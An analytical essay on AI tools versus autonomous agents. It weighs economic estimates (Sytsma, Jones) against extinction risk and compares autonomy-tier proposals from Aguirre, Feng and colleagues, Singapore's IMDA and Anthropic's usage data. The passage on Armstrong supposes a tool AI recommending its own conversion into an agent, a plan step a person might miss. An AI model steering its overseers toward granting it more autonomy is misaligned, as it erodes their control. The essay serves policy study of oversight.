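Scientist AI is a form of tool AI. Tools inform or assist people, while agents pursue a goal by taking many actions on their own. In October 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published an estimate of how much an economy would lose by using only AI tools. There is also an older argument that people will switch from tools to agents regardless of the risk.

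### Why agents might outcompete tools

The independent researcher Gwern made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, written mostly before today's language models existed. It has five main premises:

1. People want results more than advice. A driver wants to reach the destination, not to study a good route.
2. People are slow, so waiting for them limits how much time better software can save.
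3. As software improves, its supervisors eventually cause more mistakes than they correct.
4. Agents learn better, because they can choose what to examine and can test their own ideas.
5. An agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can always refrain from acting.

Gwern concludes that people who use agents will beat people who use tools, so a world that relied on tools would be unstable.

The second premise is Amdahl's law again, and it matters most where the fastest competitor wins, as in high-frequency trading. Gwern's evidence for the third is chess played by teams of people and programs. The people once contributed a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions, but from about 2007 their own mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly lost games. This is weaker evidence for other work, because everything relevant in chess is on the board, while an officer approving a strike may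 have information that the software lacks.

The fourth premise is true of training. AlphaGo reached professional strength by studying human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. But a company could train a program this way and then sell it only as an adviser. The fifth premise holds if the agent has had enough practice to learn when not to act. It concerns how well an agent can perform, and a more capable system can also do more damage.

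*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes many bounded AI services instead of one general agent. In cancer research, for example, separate systems could develop techniques, run experiments and compare proposals, while people allocated the money and oversaw clinical trials. Drexler sees no clear advantage in giving the whole job to a single agent. Some of these services would still act by themselves, so the proposal mainly limits what each system may do.

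Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over fast decisions to AI, such as those in missile guidance and trading. Strategy usually leaves more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, large general models that can do many jobs. Drexler's report gave the impression that developers would train a new model for each task. A general model can still provide a bounded service, but its owner can widen the job by changing a few instructions. Drexler also recognised that people might build agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, and considered this a particularly difficult problem.

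Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend its own conversion into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal, the AI system may be the most useful resource available, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent. Telling the tool to suggest a plan and stop would not prevent this, because the plan could still contain that step. But a person would have to carry out the plan, and could refuse if they noticed the step.

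AI companies are already trying to build agents without such a recommendation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that they are doing so because customers want agents. This supports Gwern's prediction about what people would build, but doesn't show how much more an economy with agents would produce.

### Two ways agents add to output

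Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In the tool economy, yearly output is

Y = Kᵅ(AL)¹⁻ᵅ

and in the agent economy it is

Y = Kᵅ[A(L + ωN)]¹⁻ᵅ

*Y* is output, or GDP. *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, and *L* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents at work, and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace, from 1 to 10. The parameter α sets how much output depends on capital and equals 0.35. If agents do as much work as all the human workers, labour doubles and output rises by 57%, even with no increase in physical capital.

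Agents also add to the number of researchers, who raise *A* by finding new ideas. The effective number of researchers is

R = (1 + t)H with tools, and R = H + qM with agents

*H* is the number of human researchers, and *t*, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, is the boost that tools give them. *M* is the number of agents doing research, and each is worth *q* human researchers, where *q* ranges from 1 to 20. Tools can therefore raise research effort by at most 90%, while agents can raise it without limit as their number grows.

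The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought. Higher output pays for more hardware, which runs more agents, and the agents raise output further. The tool economy lacks this feedback loop, and its growth still depends on the number of people.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities:

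| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year | Average GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The agent economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the tool economy on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large on average.

The average ratio of the economies' sizes is higher than the average growth rates imply because a few simulations had enormous growth. An economy that grows at 5.8% instead of 2.0% for 20 years ends up only about 2.1 times as large. Suppose nine agent economies end up 1.7 times as large as their tool economies and a tenth ends up 21 times as large. The average ratio is then 3.6, and the average difference in growth is about 4 percentage points, close to Sytsma's result. At the median growth rates, the agent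 economy ends up about 1.7 times as large, which is a better guide to a typical simulation.

The economy with tools did better than the one with agents in about 2% of simulations, by roughly 0.1 points a year, when agents were few and inefficient. This may be partly an artifact of the equations, in which human researchers in the agent economy lose the boost they would get from tools. Gwern's fifth premise implies that people free to use agents could also use them as tools, so they need never do worse.

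The largest gains came only when agents made up more than 90% of researchers, and the gain was small when they made up less than a quarter. By 2045, the economies above 90% were growing far faster than the tool economy, although the report gives the difference as 15, 25 and 30 percentage points in different places. Sytsma explains that ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, and only a huge number of agents can outweigh this.

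Arithmetic partly explains the threshold. If the number of human researchers is fixed, the total research workforce is twice as large as the human workforce when agents make up 50% of the total, and ten times as large when they make up 90%. Going from 50% to 90% therefore takes nine times as many agents.

Sytsma suggests that a partial move to agents may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But the simulations did not test a legal cap that would limit agents in research while still letting them do other work. A rule requiring people to approve research plans might not lower the agents' share much, since one person can approve work for many agents.

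### How the assumptions affect the gap

The AI in the two economies differs in capability as well as autonomy. Sytsma's tools are narrow, specialised systems, while the agents are at least as good as people at every task. If both economies had equally capable AI, the tool economy would have much better advisers, so the gap between the two economies would probably be smaller.

The model also understates the benefit of tools. In the model, they help researchers but do not directly help other workers, although the report cites productivity gains of 14% to 60% from AI tools in various occupations. If all workers gained that much, output would be 9% to 36% higher under the model's production function. In the simulation, the economy with tools ends up only 3% larger than the economy without AI.

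Sytsma treats agents as perfect substitutes for workers, so enough agents could replace everyone. If a fifth of all work still needed a person, labour could grow at most fivefold, however many agents there were. With the same machines and buildings, output could then rise to at most about 2.8 times its original level. Approving agents' actions could be part of the work that still needs people.

In the model, agents never cause harm, nobody shuts them down, switching to them has no costs, and displaced workers do not face long unemployment. Sytsma acknowledges these simplifications and presents the results as an upper bound on the economic gain. The model also has no rival countries, so it leaves out the pressure, described in the two-country example, to drop a limit.

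The estimate may be too low because it assumes that agents need a lot of computing power. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, and Sytsma's range for that number spans a factor of 1,000. Even at the favourable end, one agent needs about 100 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day's work for a computer doing a million billion operations a second). But the report also uses an estimate of the brain's computing power that implies about a quarter of a petaflop-day for a person's working day. If agents were that efficient, the same hardware could run about 400 times as many as Sytsma's most favourable assumption allows.

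### The price of keeping to tools

Sytsma calculates that the benefits missing from the model, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP to justify keeping to AI tools. This is a single sum for the whole period. For the United States, the lower figure is more than $30 trillion. The sum is an estimate of V, the value forgone, in the basic comparison H > V + C.

The calculation discounts future output by 8% a year. A planner who strongly dislikes risk requires the smaller benefit, because the agents' advantage depends partly on a few simulations with enormous growth, which such a planner gives less weight. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the required benefit would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual GDP.

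A temporary limit would cost less. In the median simulation, if agents could start to multiply one year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP. This figure probably overstates the cost of a year's delay, because it includes growth that would have happened without agents. The same method would give about 20% for an economy that grew at a steady 2%.

Sytsma considers the required safety benefit relatively modest because preventing human extinction would be worth far more. But limiting AI to tools might reduce the probability of extinction only slightly, so the comparison must also account for the size of that reduction.

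### How much risk the extra growth would justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. In the simplest model, using AI for another year is worthwhile if

g > 6δ

where *g* is the extra growth and δ is the chance that AI causes extinction that year. With Sytsma's average of 3.8 percentage points, the break-even risk is 3.8% ÷ 6, or about 0.63% a year.

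The acceptable risk falls as people get richer, because extra money adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose by dying. Economists use the number γ to describe how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. When γ is 2, no amount of money can raise well-being above a fixed limit.

Jones's fuller model has a single risk of extinction at the start, followed by faster growth for ever. It assumes a death rate of 1% a year and discounts the future by another 1%. When γ is 2, total well-being, measured in years of present consumption, is

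W = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

Here *g* is the economy's total growth rate. With tools, growth of 2% gives W = 350 − 25 = 325. With agents, growth of 5.8% gives W = 350 − 12.8 = 337.2. Agents are worth using only if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/337.2, or 3.6%. Even infinite wealth would raise W only to 350, which would justify an extinction risk of at most 7.1%.

Putting Sytsma's growth rates into Jones's formula gives these break-even risks:

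| | Median growth with agents (4.6%) | Average growth with agents (5.8%) | Average growth, and agents halve the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 15% | 21% | 46% |
| γ = 2 | 2.9% | 3.6% | 28% |
| γ = 3 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 26% |

If average growth with agents fell back to 2% after 20 years, the break-even risk for γ = 2 would be 2.9% instead of 3.6%.

Nobody has measured the extra risk from using agents instead of tools, which is the risk to compare with these figures. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. But that estimate covers AI of every kind, not just the extra risk from agents.

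Longer lives make a large difference because, unlike extra money, they do not lose value as people get richer. But this benefit favours agents only if tools could not help find the same cures, and Drexler's account of cancer research suggests that tools could help find at least some of them.

Whether AI lowers death rates matters even more when future generations get more weight. Jones considers a case with this greater weight and γ = 2, in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich. The acceptable risk is 3.1% if death rates stay the same and 91% if AI halves them.

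Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The result depends on how much longer survivors would live. If they lived ten times as long as they otherwise would, developing superintelligence would raise average life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below 90%. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's analysis also leaves out future generations, who account for most of what extinction would destroy.

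People could also delay using agents. Tom Houlden, who extended Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, corrected an error in August 2025 and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases. In Jones's own model, with γ = 2 and Sytsma's average growth rates, delaying agents by a year reduces total well-being by only about 0.14%. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.14 percentage points, or 0.6 points if agents would also halve the death rate.

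## Proposals for tiers of autonomy

Limiting a whole economy to AI tools would restrict harmless agents along with dangerous ones. Several proposals would instead sort AI systems or actions into autonomy tiers, each with its own requirements. Heavy requirements would apply only where autonomy is most dangerous, so most uses of AI would cost little more than they do now.

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems, of which 20 are dangerous, and a full safety review costs $500,000. Reviewing every system would cost $500 million, while reviewing only the dangerous ones would cost $10 million. But if a tiered scheme puts five of the 20 dangerous systems in a lower tier, those five go into use without a full review. The safety of a scheme therefore depends heavily on how it sorts systems, and the main proposals use quite different criteria.

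### Sorting systems by what they can do

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It is strong in generality if it can do many kinds of task, including ones it wasn't trained for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as strong only in generality.

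The number of strong traits determines the tier, and a cap on computing power applies on top:

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three traits | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
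| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove, among other features |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training or 10²⁰ a second in use | A ban until countries agree to lift the cap | The same ban |

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

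Regulators would need years to set all this up, so Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of systems that are strong in all three traits would have to pay for any harm, even if nobody could prove they were at fault. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or used little computing power. This would give companies a financial reason to build less autonomous products.

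Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of the top tiers, because scientists and doctors could do most of what they want with powerful tools. RAND's model suggests the loss would be larger, although it compares agents against less capable tools. The agents in the model produce nearly all of the extra growth. They would all be RT-3 or higher, so the heavy requirements would apply to the most valuable systems.

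### Sorting agents by the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over.
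4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for an important action.
5. Observer: the agent makes every decision, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off.

Under one proposal, an independent body, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, would issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would give the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given a particular model, set of tools and setting. To get one, the developer would supply a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below that level. The independent body would then run its own tests. Other developers could use the certificate to decide how closely to check the agent or whether it would work well with their own agents.

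An autonomy certificate would not show how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a user's approval to do so. If the user simply clicks "approve", the two agents carry similar risks despite their different autonomy levels.

The user in this scheme can also be another AI agent. A level 4 agent might therefore get all its approvals from another agent, so a law meant to keep people involved would have to require that the approver be human.

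### Sorting single actions by reversibility and harm

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official advice from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that organisations using agents judge them partly by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. For example, an agent can move an internal meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email it sent to a customer.

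One proposal is to require human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments or permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own thresholds, for example by requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how this can save labour. Dayos, a Singapore software company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent settles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent finds the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

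Dayos's agent handles 900 of every 1,000 requests. If each approval took five minutes, approving all of the agent's work would take engineers 75 hours. Under Dayos's tiers, they approve only 300 requests, which would take 25 hours. However, the case study gives no error rates, and Dayos sells the platform its agent runs on.

Nair (2026), in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, reports that China's three-tier framework for AI agents took effect in July. The tiers range from decisions that only people may make to actions that agents may take by themselves.

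### Four systems under the three schemes

Four systems show how much the schemes disagree:

- An interceptor drone finds and attacks incoming drones while a person watches and can stop it.
- A trading program buys and sells shares all day, and its owner can only switch it off.
- A robot laboratory chooses and runs its own experiments within an approved project.
- A general research agent works for days with web access and the ability to run code, and contacts a person only when it is stuck or needs permission.

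| | Aguirre's tier | Feng and colleagues' level | Actions needing approval under IMDA's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | RT-1, or RT-2 if it matches expert pilots | 5 | The attack |
| Trading program | RT-1, or RT-2 if it matches expert traders | 5 | Large or unusual trades |
| Robot laboratory | RT-1 or RT-2, or RT-3 if an expert-level general model runs it | 5, or 4 if it asks before risky experiments | Dangerous or unusual experiments |
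| Research agent | RT-3, or RT-4 if its model exceeds the cap | 4 | Payments, outside messages and permanent deletions |

The trading program is near the bottom of Aguirre's scheme and at the top of Feng and colleagues'. Aguirre lists trading bots as strongly autonomous, but a narrow one without expert skill is only RT-1. Such a program can lose a fortune in minutes, as Knight Capital's did. Knight's software might not have fallen into any of Aguirre's tiers, because it followed fixed rules and Aguirre defines AI as software that learns. A regulator could still demand a safety case for an RT-1 system, but nothing in the tier's definition would single out the trading program. The cap on computing power would not restrict it either, since simple trading software uses very little.

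The trading program is rated level 5, or highly autonomous, but a thermostat probably would be too. The rating means that nobody approves the system's decisions. It doesn't measure whether those decisions matter.

Sorting actions one by one can also miss a danger that comes from their total. A person who saw any one of Knight's trades would have had little reason to stop it. If a regulator instead treated every trade as an irreversible payment that requires approval, high-speed trading would end.

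If an interceptor's target is a fast missile rather than a slow drone, there may be no time to get approval for the action that most needs it. IMDA's advice, written for organisations rather than armies, has no equivalent of Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised local defence.

The danger of the robot laboratory depends on whether it bakes powders or grows viruses. Aguirre accepts that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. That exception makes sense, but it means the three traits aren't enough to sort systems by danger.

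The schemes also differ over what counts as a limit on the research agent. If its developer removed its web access and made it ask before every step, Feng and colleagues would move it to a lower level, because they measure how much the developer has designed the agent to do without a user. Aguirre would leave it in RT-3 if somebody could easily undo these changes. Aguirre's approach is safer when a user might remove the limits, but it gives the developer less reason to add them.

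### Can anyone measure autonomy?

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by first having it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is level 5. Otherwise, a person helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, then more in each round until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

The test's result depends on the tasks and the pass mark, since the same agent may need no help with easy work and a lot with hard work. It also depends on the agent's ability. If an agent asks for help only when stuck, a better model could move it up a level without any change to its rules for consulting the user. The levels were meant to separate autonomy from capability, but the test doesn't fully do that.

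Autonomy is also hard to measure in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it stopped. The median was about 45 seconds. The time exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic warns that running time is an imperfect measure, because a better model may finish the same job sooner and so appear less autonomous.

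Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy and risk of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, from 1 to 10. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. If they were, rating each action separately could understate the danger of trading, just as a check on single trades would have missed Knight's problem.

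Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, which is encouraging for action-based tiers. If a person needs two minutes to review an action, checking 1,000 of them takes about 33 hours, but checking only the eight irreversible ones takes 16 minutes. The saving may be smaller in other fields, because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test and undo changes. "Irreversible" also needs a careful definition. An agent that sends copies of patient records to the wrong person leaves the database unchanged, but nobody can undo the leak.

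The study found some kind of human involvement in 73% of actions. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true figure is probably lower. But people may also have reviewed some results later, outside Anthropic's view. A regulator with only one company's data would likewise not know whether its figure was too high or too low.

### New tools can change the tier

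An agent that only reads files can do much more damage once its owner lets it write to a database. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a new tool or setting can invalidate the agent's certificate, and the developer must then renew it. If a developer changes an agent every two weeks and renewal takes four, the agent will never have a valid certificate for its current version. Feng and colleagues would speed up renewal for minor changes, but someone must decide which changes are minor.

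A single tool can also allow a huge range of actions. IMDA notes that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. The certificate might list the browser as one tool, even though a browser gives the agent access to banks, shops and email.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps, shows how hard this is to track. Users can add skills written by outsiders, and its default settings are permissive. IMDA suggests using several such agents with narrow permissions rather than giving one unrestricted access. It also prefers blocking a tool over telling the agent in writing not to use it, because the agent may forget the instruction or an attacker may bypass it.

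The drug company MSD uses a similar control. By default, it lets agents built into other companies' software act only within that software. This prevents some useful work across systems, but it also means a change to one supplier's agent can't easily affect the rest of the company.

Aguirre's definition avoids some of this trouble by counting what somebody could easily make a system do. A general chat model would already count as autonomous if a developer could turn it into an agent in an afternoon. Most of today's leading models would therefore fall under RT-3, even those that many people use only to answer questions. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

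### Users hand over more control

A tier based on the user's role also depends on the user continuing to play that role. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

This probably overstates how much any one person changes, because people who trust the tool may be more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions. New users also start with settings that require approval, so some of the change may come from people switching to the settings they already wanted. Still, classifying Claude Code by its default settings would misrepresent much of its use.

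Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. That behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the five levels. These users have stopped approving actions, which suggests level 5, but users can't redirect a level 5 agent. Pausing an agent and asking for changes belongs to level 3.

Giving agents more control can be reasonable as they improve. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude also limited its own autonomy by asking questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

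But among customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic, which sells these agents, concludes that governments should not require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The study shows that many people stop approving each action, but it does not measure how much harm results, because it did not count accidents or errors that users missed.

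All these figures are from early 2026 or before, and people now use such tools heavily. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with it. A certificate could stop users from moving to a higher level only if the software enforced the limit. If the software enforced it only for irreversible actions, users could still skip the other approvals, as many already do.

### Have models passed Aguirre's cap?

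The cap of 10²⁷ operations that Aguirre proposed in March 2025 was higher than the amount used to train any model at the time, so it would have restricted only future models.

The strongest current models have probably passed the cap. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, half the cap. Epoch also found that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth it doubles every six months, so leading models would have reached the cap around the start of 2026. This is an extrapolation, because the main developers do not appear to have published figures for their newest models.

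Aguirre's cap is stricter than it looks because a model's total includes the computation used to train any model that generated its training data. Two models that each need 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train would be under the cap if counted separately. If the second were trained on the first one's output, its total would be 1.2 × 10²⁷, which is over the cap.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers do more with the same computing power. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate applied to leading models, a developer could now match a March 2025 model at the cap with a fifth of the computation. The cap would then ban some models while allowing others that are just as capable.

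Aguirre expected such problems and would let an agency raise or lower the number. But a country that adopted the original cap today might have to ban models already in wide use. Adopting it would therefore probably mean giving up a great deal, when less than two years ago it would have meant giving up almost nothing.

### Written rules in practice

In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and officials met in Singapore to discuss AI safety. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries then helped produce a statement of research priorities, with a companion report on managing agents. The companion report lists ten principles, none of which sets a maximum level of autonomy. They include giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records of its actions, making sure people can interrupt it, and maintaining human oversight.

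The contributors see doubts about agents' reliability and security as a major obstacle to adoption. If they are right, some limits could make agents more valuable to people, because a company that would never use an unrestricted agent might use one it can interrupt. They don't estimate the size of this effect. They also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if companies had used them.

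The Pentagon's experience shows that a written rule can have little effect. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. A 2021 memorandum set out six broad tenets for applying them. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), these stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but they are guidance rather than binding instructions.

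GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, each about one AI project. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. But most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Results from ten selected projects don't establish how common these gaps are across the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had reported by February.

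The meaning of the guidelines has also changed. GAO reports that under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, responsible AI means using models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, so responsible AI can now be a reason to remove a limit on autonomy. Hegseth argued that month that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment".

Staffing is another weakness. The Pentagon authorised ten positions for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were filled by February 2026. If those three people had to review all 378 uses every year, they would have less than two working days for each. The armed services and defence agencies carry out the guidelines themselves, so the division doesn't have to do all the work, but officials told GAO that better access to expertise would help them. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage, though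 NPR reports that it had not done so by 22 October.

Tier schemes would need more expert staff. Aguirre wants national authorities in every country where people can use an RT-2 system to approve a safety case and independent audits for it. A government without enough qualified reviewers might be tempted to move systems to a lower tier.
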